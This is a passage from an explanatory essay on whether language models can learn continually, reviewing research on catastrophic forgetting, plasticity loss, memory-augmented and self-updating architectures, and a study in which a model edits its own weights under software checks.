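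Notes have not made a model measurably better at tasks that share no facts or procedures with earlier ones, or let it reliably drop outdated beliefs. They have also tended to decay over hundreds of revisions. None of these studies tested the third demand, forming concepts that later learning builds on, in a way comparable to Byrnes's textbook on an unknown science. Weight updates have not met this demand either. Qwen reached 29% on new rules by catching up with a model that already knew how to solve such puzzles.

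Training and notes may also work best in sequence. Jung and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights on the first 20 of their simulated workdays, using a larger teacher that could see corrections. They then froze the model and tested it on the next ten days, which were harder. Training raised accuracy from 10.1% to 21.8% with Claude Code and Mem0. Some of that was general improvement, because accuracy also rose from 9.2% to 16.8% with no memory system. But in another set-up, the share of the model's notes that recorded one of the procedures it was supposed to follow also rose, from 24% to 41%. A developer could therefore train a model to take better notes and still release it frozen, which would remove some of the failures that now support the sceptics' case.

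## Why changing the weights damages earlier knowledge

Training gave Qwen some general skill at puzzles that notes did not, but Lenton and colleagues then stopped training it. A continual learner would have to keep changing its weights for years, and each change would alter weights that already hold what it had learned. According to the architecture claim, an autoregressive language model would fail even if its developer allowed these changes. One reason for thinking so is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989, when networks were tiny.

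### How one lesson overwrites another

Forgetting follows from ordinary gradient descent, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 0), which it currently answers with 1. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ but doesn't change w₂, because the second input is zero and w₂ has no effect on the answer. Training ends at w₁ = 3, which makes the new answer correct but changes the answer to (1, 1) from 2 to 4.

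The network could have fit both examples. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, it would output 2 for the old input and 3 for the new one. Gradient descent did not find these weights because it used only the loss on the new example, which does not include the error on the old one.

In a network of any size, one update with step size η changes the answer to an old input by about

Δf(old) ≈ −η ∇f(old) · ∇L(new)

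Here ∇f(old) lists how strongly each weight affects the old answer, and ∇L(new) lists how strongly each weight affects the loss on the new example. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is zero, the update preserves the old answer. The total is usually not zero, because the network uses the same weights for many purposes. This sharing also lets the network generalise, so training on an example about the warehouse in Leeds can improve or worsen its answers about other warehouses.

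A developer could prevent all forgetting by freezing the weights, but then the model would learn nothing. This is the extreme case of the stability–plasticity dilemma, the trade-off between keeping old knowledge (stability) and being able to learn (plasticity). *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces the term to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

### Ways to limit the damage

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. If the two-weight network alternates between its two examples, it gradually moves towards w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Large models need little replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that forgetting eases when as little as 1% of the training mixture comes from the original pretraining data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues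 combined some replay with a step size that they raised again and then lowered. Models of up to ten billion weights trained this way did as well as models retrained from scratch on the old and new data together.

Replay requires somebody to keep the old data. An AI company already has its pretraining text, but the operator of a model that learns from a client's confidential emails may have no right to store them.

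Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, looked for a method that did not need old examples. Their elastic weight consolidation slows learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. If θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + ∑ᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, Fᵢ estimates how quickly task A would suffer if weight i moved, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights. When the team made all the springs equally stiff, the network kept much of task A but could not learn task B properly.

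They tested the method on an agent that learned ten Atari games in turns, and capped its score on each game at 1, about human level. With ordinary training, the agent forgot each game as it learned the next, so its total score over all ten games stayed below 1. With the penalty, it learned to play several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran a replication on images of digits, published under the original title, and also found much less forgetting, though the penalty slightly impaired the learning of new tasks.

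The two-weight network shows a weakness of such penalties. Its old answer depends equally on both weights, so the penalty resists changes to both equally. With λ = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, training ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and the network is wrong by 1 on both examples. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering w₂ would make up for raising w₁. A penalty that covered every pair of weights would lead to the right solution here, but for a billion weights it would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers.

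Other methods store new lessons in new weights. Some networks add a new part for every task, which prevents forgetting but makes the network larger. A LoRA adapter is much smaller. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains nearly 17 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place, even this small change affects every input that passes through the layer.

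### Staying close to the original model

The choice of training answers also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They taught each subject either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on supplied answers, then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities. Fine-tuned models could do as well on the new subject, but they lost old abilities, especially when the subject was mathematics.

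To find out what determined the loss, Shenfeld and colleagues compared a dozen or so possible predictors on a small image task that they could repeat many times. The best was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers differ from the original's:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = ∑ᵧ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and new models give to answer y. Measured on the new task alone, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. In the language models the divergence accounted for 71%.

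Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because the model learns from its own answers (on-policy training). Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a question 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding both correct answers moves them towards 75% and 25%, which preserves the model's three-to-one preference for the first. Training on an answer key that lists only the second would push that answer towards 100%. Either method would make the model always right, but the answer key would also remove its preference for the first answer. Because the model uses the same weights for other tasks, such unnecessary changes affect those tasks too.

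Limiting forgetting does not require reinforcement learning. On the image task, the team identified the fully correct set of labels closest to the original model's behaviour, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

This remedy suits skills better than facts. If a model never generates the answer that the Leeds warehouse closes at three on Fridays, training can't reward that answer. The fact has to come from outside the model, and learning it means moving the model towards an answer to which it had assigned a very low probability.

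### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of continual learning they could devise. They invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained Qwen3-4B on them one at a time. After each fact, they merged the adapter into the model's weights, and they never replayed earlier facts. After the twentieth, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen.

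| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Copying answers written by a version of itself that could read the fact | 13% |
| Writing its own answers and matching that version's probabilities | 27% or 31%, depending on the measure of difference |
| 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences | 46% |

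On-policy training beat training the model to copy prepared answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples beat both. With a second set of invented facts, training on repeated statements left 3%, while training on varied examples left 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues then varied how they taught one fact and, separately, how they taught the ten facts that followed. When the later facts came as repeated statements, accuracy on the first fell to 8% or 9%, however the model had learned it. When the later facts came as varied examples, accuracy on the first was between 44% and 48%. A developer therefore could not protect a fact just by teaching it well once. Every later update would need the same care, including those based on whatever users type.

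The models retained traces of the forgotten facts. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, but typically kept about 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the fact's statement. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. Repetition may have taught the model to answer almost any question with a recent sentence, which would block access to older facts without erasing them. O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they did not show that the lost answers were recoverable. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen cites related work in which retraining only a network's output layers restored old abilities fairly easily.

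Varied examples did not protect the model's other abilities. After it was trained on twenty facts, its average score on general questions, including school mathematics, fell from 81% to 62%. Separating the updates did not clearly help either. A penalty that pushed each new adapter away from the directions used by earlier ones cut their overlap by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

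Keeping the facts as notes in the prompt would have worked better than training on them. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact back in the prompt, even the damaged model answered 77% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 46% from its weights. All twenty facts, at a sentence each, take up only a few hundred tokens. The experiment is harsh in some ways, since the model is small, the facts mostly contradict what it knew, and there was no replay. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference between them. Still, a learner that is supposed to work for years would need to learn far more than twenty facts.

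### Networks that stop learning

A network that remembers everything still fails as a continual learner if it can no longer learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured this loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on new pictures of them. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

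An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The group found the same decline with many designs and settings. A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about three million steps and then got worse, although its environment had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt.

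Inside the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive or duplicated one another, and the weights had often grown large. A new network starts with small random weights, which give its units a wide variety of responses for gradient descent to work with. Long training uses up that variety. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. For every unit it tracks a running score

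u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| ∑ₖ |wₖ|

where h is the unit's output and the wₖ are the weights on its outgoing connections. A low score means that the unit contributes little to the next layer. From time to time the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that at first the new unit does not affect the network's answers. It also protects new units from replacement for a while, since they all start with a score of zero. In one experiment the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

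Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning for as long as the group ran them. The *Nature* paper concludes that lasting plasticity requires a random element like the one in this method, which is a stronger claim than its results support. On the ImageNet tasks, a standard penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. With the same penalty, a larger network that learned 100 classes of object in stages ended about 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed that gap.

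Dohare and colleagues say the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning". Their evidence therefore counts against standard training methods, and gives no reason to think a language model's architecture prevents lasting plasticity.

### Sutton's cure for forgetting

These experiments do not show that forgetting is "totally curable", as Sutton claimed on the Sequoia Capital podcast. The ImageNet test never returned to old tasks, and the 100-class experiment kept training the network on old classes throughout, so neither measured forgetting. His cure also gives every weight its own step size, which the network learns along with the weights. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. This resembles Kirkpatrick's springs, except that the network learns from experience which weights to protect.

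The two-weight network shows why Sutton wants fresh units as well. If both weights have tiny step sizes, the network keeps the old answer but can't learn the new one. Suppose it also has a random unit that happens to compute x₁ − x₂. This unit outputs 0 for the old input and 1 for the new one, so an outgoing weight of 2 makes both answers right. Few random units would be this suitable, so Sutton's method keeps proposing units and uses gradient descent to find the useful ones.

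No one knows whether this works in a large language model. Sutton hopes to combine the two elements successfully "in the next couple years". Javed says many researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018, but they used a set of problems specified in advance, whereas Oak Lab wants a method that works on a single stream of experience. He expects that a language model trained with these algorithms from the start could learn without catastrophic forgetting.

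Training a new model is expensive, but the need for one does not support the architecture claim. Javed also predicts that results from this approach will get worse before they get better, and doubts that companies with products to sell will pursue it.

### What scale has changed

Lampinen thinks that earlier research on continual learning misled people because it used small networks, often trained from scratch. Developers already train large language models in a series of very different stages. He argues that this would not work if each stage badly damaged what the model had learned earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues review several studies in which pretrained models forgot less than untrained ones and larger models forgot less than smaller ones. One suggested reason is that large networks represent different things in more nearly perpendicular directions, which brings the product in the formula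 for Δf closer to zero.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines how learning some tasks can erase others within a single training run. In one experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task from small artificial networks for 1,280 steps at a time, then briefly brought it back. Narrow networks learned a little at each return and lost it in between, while wide ones retained what they learned and built on it. The researchers attribute this to wide networks learning the common tasks almost completely. Their errors on those tasks become small, so the resulting updates are too small to overwrite the rare task. Among language models with four million to four billion weights, only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex. Updates for different tasks also conflicted less in those models.

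During pretraining, however, a model sees rare tasks again and common ones often, whereas a deployed model that spent a year on delivery schedules might never see chemistry again. The success of training in stages is also limited evidence, because developers run only a few stages, choose the data for each and test the result before release.

Other measurements suggest that making models larger partly postpones forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in the Pythia family of models fell from 3.1 nats, the unit of loss used in pretraining, at 160 million weights to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the larger models had also seen less new text per weight, and with more new text forgetting was "deferred rather than absent". A model with 410 million weights forgot 1.27 nats after training on 400 million tokens of program code, so its typical probability for the right token fell to 28% of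 its earlier value. Changing the training algorithm removed more than half of that forgetting and helped the model learn the code better. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence on model size as mixed and cites a study in which longer training cancelled the benefit of larger models.

For plasticity, there is now a direct measurement in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), the first of whom also worked on the *Nature* study, asked *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with between 5 million and 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens of each per turn. After every full rotation they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly it learned. At first, knowing other languages helped most of the models. Eventually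 every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, and larger models reached that point later. The turning point followed

T ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ P^0.83

where P is the number of weights outside the token tables and T is the number of five-billion-token turns. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues calculate that a model with one billion weights would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together from the start, so sudden changes of subject are not the only cause.

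If the formula held for a trillion weights, the turning point would come at about 540 trillion tokens, far beyond the 20 trillion that LeCun gives as typical for training. This extrapolates the formula to a model 3,000 times larger than any the team tested. A seven-billion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens would already be past its turning point when it was released. A user who typed a million tokens a day would add fewer than four billion in ten years. By this measure, pretraining would use up far more of a model's plasticity than later learning from the user would, although thousands of small updates from one user might reduce plasticity faster than the large batches in the experiment did.

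The turning point marks the start of a slow decline, and the effects in the larger models were small. This evidence fits Lampinen's claim that scale and pretraining have substantially reduced both problems without necessarily eliminating them. It supports adding new training rounds to a large model, but nobody has shown that such a model stays reliable through years of learning from one example at a time.

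### What a perfect learner would have to remember

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) reports the two results in its title, which seem to show that the problem can never be solved. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

For each task t, they consider the set Sₜ of all weight settings that perform acceptably on it, by any standard one likes. A learner that never forgets must, after t tasks, have weights in the intersection

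θₜ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₜ

and must manage this for every sequence of tasks it might meet. Finding a point in the intersection is at least as hard as deciding whether the intersection is empty. For sets with complicated enough shapes, Knoblauch and colleagues argue, that decision is NP-hard.

The two-weight network also illustrates the memory result. The settings that give the correct output for the old input form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and those that give the correct output for the new input form the line w₁ = 3. The lines cross at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. But a learner that keeps only its current weights, 1 and 1, cannot find that point, because infinitely many lines pass through (1, 1) and the weights do not show which one the old task required. The learner must also store the line in some form. The general theorem is that if later tasks could single out any setting, an optimal learner must be able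 to reconstruct a representative of every kind of solution that is still acceptable.

The hardness result is less worrying than it sounds. Knoblauch and colleagues say that it covers even a linear model that must keep each of its errors below a limit. That appears to be a mistake, because the limits are linear inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all or show that none exist. The problem is hard for neural networks, but not because they learn tasks in sequence. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that fitting even a single set of examples exactly can be NP-hard for a network of three units. Developers can still train far larger networks because they need good weights for the data they have, not a guarantee for all possible data.

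Like the proof that hallucination is inevitable, these two results don't depend on next-token prediction, so they apply to every kind of learner, arguably including people. A dispatcher who has forgotten last year's closing times is not an optimal learner in this sense, but her employer may find her perfectly reliable. Language models' size may help them keep earlier knowledge, since a network with billions of weights usually has many acceptable settings for each task, and the larger these sets of settings are, the more likely they are to overlap across tasks.

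The memory theorem is more useful as practical advice. A penalty like Kirkpatrick's replaces the true set of acceptable weights with a simple shape around the current ones, and when this approximation is poor, the learner forgets. Replay stores examples from which the learner can work out the true set again. In the two-weight network, a single stored example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, recovers the whole line of acceptable weights. Under the theorem, the learner can keep this information anywhere, including outside its weights. A model that updates its weights may therefore still need a store of original records, like those that helped frozen agents more than their own summaries did.

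## Models built to change their weights while in use

Most of the language models in the forgetting experiments had been trained to work well with fixed weights and were made to learn something new only afterwards. Since the start of 2025, several teams have built language models that change some of their own weights during use, and a few have trained the models in advance to do this well. These models still write one token at a time, so they are the most direct test of the architecture claim. A model counts against that claim only if its weight changes last and make it better at something.

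### Training on the text as it arrives

A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe a model that attends to only about the latest 8,000 tokens. It retains information from earlier tokens by training on the text as it processes it.

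At each position the model predicts the next token, receives the actual one and computes the usual loss ℓₜ. After every batch of b tokens it changes its weights W by

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) ∑ₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens in batch i. This is the update that developers use in pretraining, but here it happens while somebody is using the model. The team set b to about 1,000, because updates after every single token were slow and unstable.

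Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The team updated only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks and froze everything else. They also gave those blocks a second MLP that never changes, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a model with 24 blocks, updating six was enough for the model to benefit fully from longer text, but updating one or three was not.

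Researchers had tried training on the text during use for years, with modest results. Tandon and colleagues blame the starting weights. Pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they are, and such weights may be a poor place to start learning from. The team therefore added an outer loop, which trains the starting weights W₀ to give a low loss while the updates are running. With one token per update, the outer loss is

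L(W₀) = (1/T) ∑ₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Each Wₜ₋₁ depends on the starting weights W₀ through all the earlier updates, so the outer loop has to compute how changing W₀ would alter each update.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why this matters. It outputs a × b, and only b can change during use. The right output is 0 in half of all documents and 10 in the other half, so the best output before reading anything is 5. Both a = 1, b = 5 and a = 10, b = 0.5 produce it. Suppose the model then takes one gradient step on a document where the answer is 10, with a learning rate of η = 0.01 and a loss of half the squared error. From the first starting point, b and the output both rise to 5.05. From the second, b rises to 1 and the output rises to 10. Ordinary pretraining doesn't favor either starting point, because their losses are equal before the step. The outer loop favors the second because its loss is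 lower after the step.

In a test on a small network without attention, updates from ordinary starting weights hardly helped. With the outer loop, the same network predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

### Better prediction, worse recall

The largest model in the study had three billion weights, was trained on 164 billion tokens, and processed texts of up to 128,000 tokens. It predicted text better than a transformer of the same size with full attention at every length tested, and at 128,000 tokens it was 2.7 times as fast. A model with the same short attention window but no weight updates fell further behind as the text grew.

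Most of the model's advantage over full attention came early in the text, and some of it appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before any weights had changed. Tandon and colleagues suggest that frozen weights have to work for everything a text might contain, while weights that will soon change only have to suit the present passage. If so, a model whose weights will change later can have an advantage before they do. The updates then kept the model ahead as the text went on.

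The self-updating model was very bad at recalling details. When a pass-key was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the transformer with full attention found it 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6% of the time. A model with only the short window found it 7% of the time, so the updates did not help. Compressing text into weights discards details that look irrelevant, such as a pass-key in the middle of an unrelated passage. A model like this might learn how a firm writes its orders but still lose the closing time in Leeds. Saved notes are far better for keeping new information, which is the easiest of the demands on a continual learner.

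The model updates after every 1,000 tokens, including tokens it wrote itself. That could be dangerous, because Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. Tandon and colleagues had the model write 8,000-token continuations of books and used a separate Qwen model to measure how predictable they were. They were more predictable than continuations from the transformer with full attention. The team also read about twenty samples and found them reasonable. These tests were limited, and the risk would grow over months of use.

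Books may also be the wrong training data for the outer loop. Training on them teaches the model to learn whatever helps it predict the rest of a book, and few books record somebody trying a task, failing, hearing why and trying again. Long records of such attempts would probably produce a model that learns better on the job, but hardly any are public.

### A memory that records surprises

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put the changing weights in a separate network. Their models, built at Google, use attention for the current stretch of text and a small memory network M for what came before. For each token the model computes a key k and a value v, as an attention layer does, and trains the memory to return v when given k. The memory changes at every token, by

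Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient measures how wrong the memory was, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise. If the memory already returns "three" for the Leeds warehouse on a Friday, reading that fact again changes almost nothing, but if it returns "five", the change is large. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries over part of the previous change, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The term αₜ makes the memory forget. The model learns during ordinary training how to compute ηₜ, θₜ and αₜ from the current token.

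α has to be chosen carefully. If it were always 0.001, a stored fact would fade to 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. But with no forgetting, the memory would fill up. When the team removed forgetting, accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. In three tests of finding a hidden item in 16,000 tokens, the best version succeeded at least 95% of the time, while Mamba2, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, never exceeded about 5%. After fine-tuning, a small Titans model beat GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned for the task, at combining facts scattered through very long documents. Behrouz and colleagues report that the design works on contexts of more than two million tokens.

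Google had not released the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own small version. Adding the memory raised the model's ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44 on a test of predicting which film a person will watch next, although an older method still did slightly better. To test learning during use more directly, they trained a model on 30% of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory keep updating. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly fell.

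Di Nepi and colleagues suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their model was tiny and filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so the result is weak evidence about Titans at full size. It does separate two abilities that long-context tests measure together. A memory can help a model carry information from the start of a text to the end without helping it get better at its task over time.

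### Blocks that change at different speeds

Three of the same researchers then proposed a more general scheme in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). They describe a transformer as a system with only two speeds of change, since what attention holds changes with every token and the weights never change. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new long-term memories.

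Their remedy is to fill the gap with a chain of MLP blocks, each with its own interval C. At step i the weights θ of a block change by

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − ∑ₜ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ; xₜ) if C divides i, and θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ otherwise

where the sum covers the inputs xₜ since the block's last update. With intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, for example, the blocks would change 1,000 times, 100 times and 10 times over a million tokens. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that the fast block can then partly recover it.

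Their model, Hope, combines these blocks with a form of Titans that also learns, as it reads, how to compute its keys, values and learning rates. Another version, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and changes only the MLPs. To test continual learning, the team converted existing Llama models with three and eight billion weights and trained them on 15 billion more tokens, less than a thousandth of the amount used to train a typical model.

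In one group of tests, models had to sort text into a growing set of categories, such as 77 kinds of question that a bank's customers ask. Hope was more accurate than both Kirkpatrick's elastic weight consolidation and the same Llama models relying on context alone.

The most striking test used Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. The models had little prior ability in either language, and had to learn each from material in their context and translate phrases into English. With one language at a time, Hope did about as well as an ordinary model or better. When the models learned the two languages in succession, the ordinary model's translations dropped almost to the level of its pretraining alone. Hope lost less with each added level of memory, and with three added levels it nearly matched the ordinary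 model's results on single languages.

A language is a system of interdependent rules, so this test is closer to Byrnes's unknown textbook than a list of facts is. The resemblance is limited, because translating into English mostly attaches new words and grammar to ideas the model already has, and there were only two languages to learn. A harness could also have prevented the ordinary model's failure by loading the material for one language at a time, since the model did well in that condition. The experiment therefore supports the claim that context alone is not enough, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the frozen-core claim.

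The team also trained Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on common-sense questions, against 53.4% for a transformer of the same size, but was worse at finding facts in a text it had just read. Hope also always correctly identified whether a string contained an odd number of ones, a kind of problem that ordinary transformers fail to solve. The transformer scored 46% on one set of strings and zero on another. Byrnes's argument relies partly on the fixed number of stages in a forward pass, and a state that changes from one update to the next avoids that limit. The LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, also scored 100%, so a model can avoid the limit without updating its weights.

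Behrouz and colleagues regard catastrophic forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a network of limited size, and they do not think they have solved it.

### Models that prepare their own lessons

The systems above learn from text as it arrives, whereas SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), has the model rewrite the text first. The model turns a passage into a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the step size. Software trains the model on the self-edit, then tests it on questions without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write self-edits that lead to better answers.

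On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, training on these lessons instead of the passages raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. The lessons also worked better than ones written by GPT-4.1. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples teach more than repeated statements. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system. SEAL allows only data and settings for a fixed training procedure, so people still decide how the model learns from the lessons it writes.

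Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an expert's worked example c in its context, and the student has only the task x. The student writes an answer, and training reduces

L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

which is the difference between the probabilities that student and teacher give to each token of that answer. (In practice the team got better results with the two swapped, and used a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher.) In this way, what the model could do only with an example in front of it moves into its weights.

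On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with seven billion weights solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when it acted as the teacher, with an example to follow. The teacher's answers also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples, with a divergence of 0.68 nats against 1.26. By the rule in *RL's Razor*, that should mean less forgetting. When a model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence from such a teacher, it kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning got worse at each skill as soon as training on the next one began.

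O'Neill and colleagues found that facts are harder to teach with methods of this kind. The method is also limited by what the teacher can understand from its context. If Byrnes is right that a model cannot grasp a new science from a textbook in its context, the first round of self-distillation will teach it little. But each round also changes the teacher, so a model that had absorbed the first chapter might then be able to follow the second, and it could keep learning concepts that build on earlier ones. Testing the method on three unrelated skills cannot show whether this would happen, because none of the skills depends on another.

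Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, removes the training step from use altogether. Its Doc-to-LoRA, released in February 2026, trains a second network H, known as a hypernetwork, to read a document and output a LoRA adapter for the main model:

(A, B) = H(document; φ)  W′ = W + BA

The hypernetwork's weights φ stay fixed in use. The hypernetwork has learned from many earlier cases to estimate the result of gradient descent on a document, so the main model can take in a new document almost at once. These estimates should be least reliable for documents unlike any the hypernetwork trained on, and those documents matter most for learning something new.

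### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (19 November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues reported a method that uses no gradients. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, its own graded answers to mathematics problems and a session to improve itself. The model could write code that read and replaced its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the original and edited versions on the same problems. The software blocked any code that computed gradients.

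One function available to the model changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

where u is a direction, of length one, in the network's internal activity. The edit weakens whatever W writes along u by a fraction α and leaves the rest alone. If activity of strength 10 along u accompanies a certain kind of failure, an edit with α = 0.3 reduces it to 7.

In the main series of sessions, the software checked each finished edit on practice problems that the model could not use, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. It withdrew the edit in five of the first eight sessions. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another reached 61.3%.

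These gains came largely from reducing the number of answers that ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. Many of the model's earlier answers had failed this way, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The instructions were to make an edit that would reduce such failures. The successful edits probably let the model use mathematical ability it already had, rather than teaching it any mathematics.

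The model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. The researchers filled eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong noise, and the copy then solved almost nothing. They told the model only that some values were corrupted, and it found the matrix and wrote new values. The copy's score on the mathematics problems rose from zero to 33%, and it regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks that were not used in the repair.

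Smaller models in the same family failed. The two-billion-weight model made no edit. The four-billion-weight model made edits that left it unable to solve any problem in its own tests, then withdrew them. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. One family and a few sessions per size are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that stronger models may do better.

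Fan and colleagues show that the accuracy of the model in use rose over eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so its edit replaced the earlier ones instead of building on them. A continual learner would have to start each session from the weights the previous one produced, and its edits might then interfere with one another.

### What happens to the changes

| System | What changes | When it changes | What became of the change in the experiments |
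|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Every 1,000 tokens or so | Reset for each new document |
| Titans | A separate memory network | As each token arrives | Lost with the context |
| Hope | MLP blocks with different intervals, and the memory | From often to rarely | Tested within one stream of text |
| SEAL | The model's weights, by fine-tuning | After the model has written a lesson | Can be kept |
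| Self-distillation | The model's weights, by fine-tuning | In a separate training phase | Kept through three skills |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An added adapter | Once per document | Can be stored or removed |
| Self-rewriting | Chosen weight matrices | At the end of a session | Can be kept, but the next session began without it |

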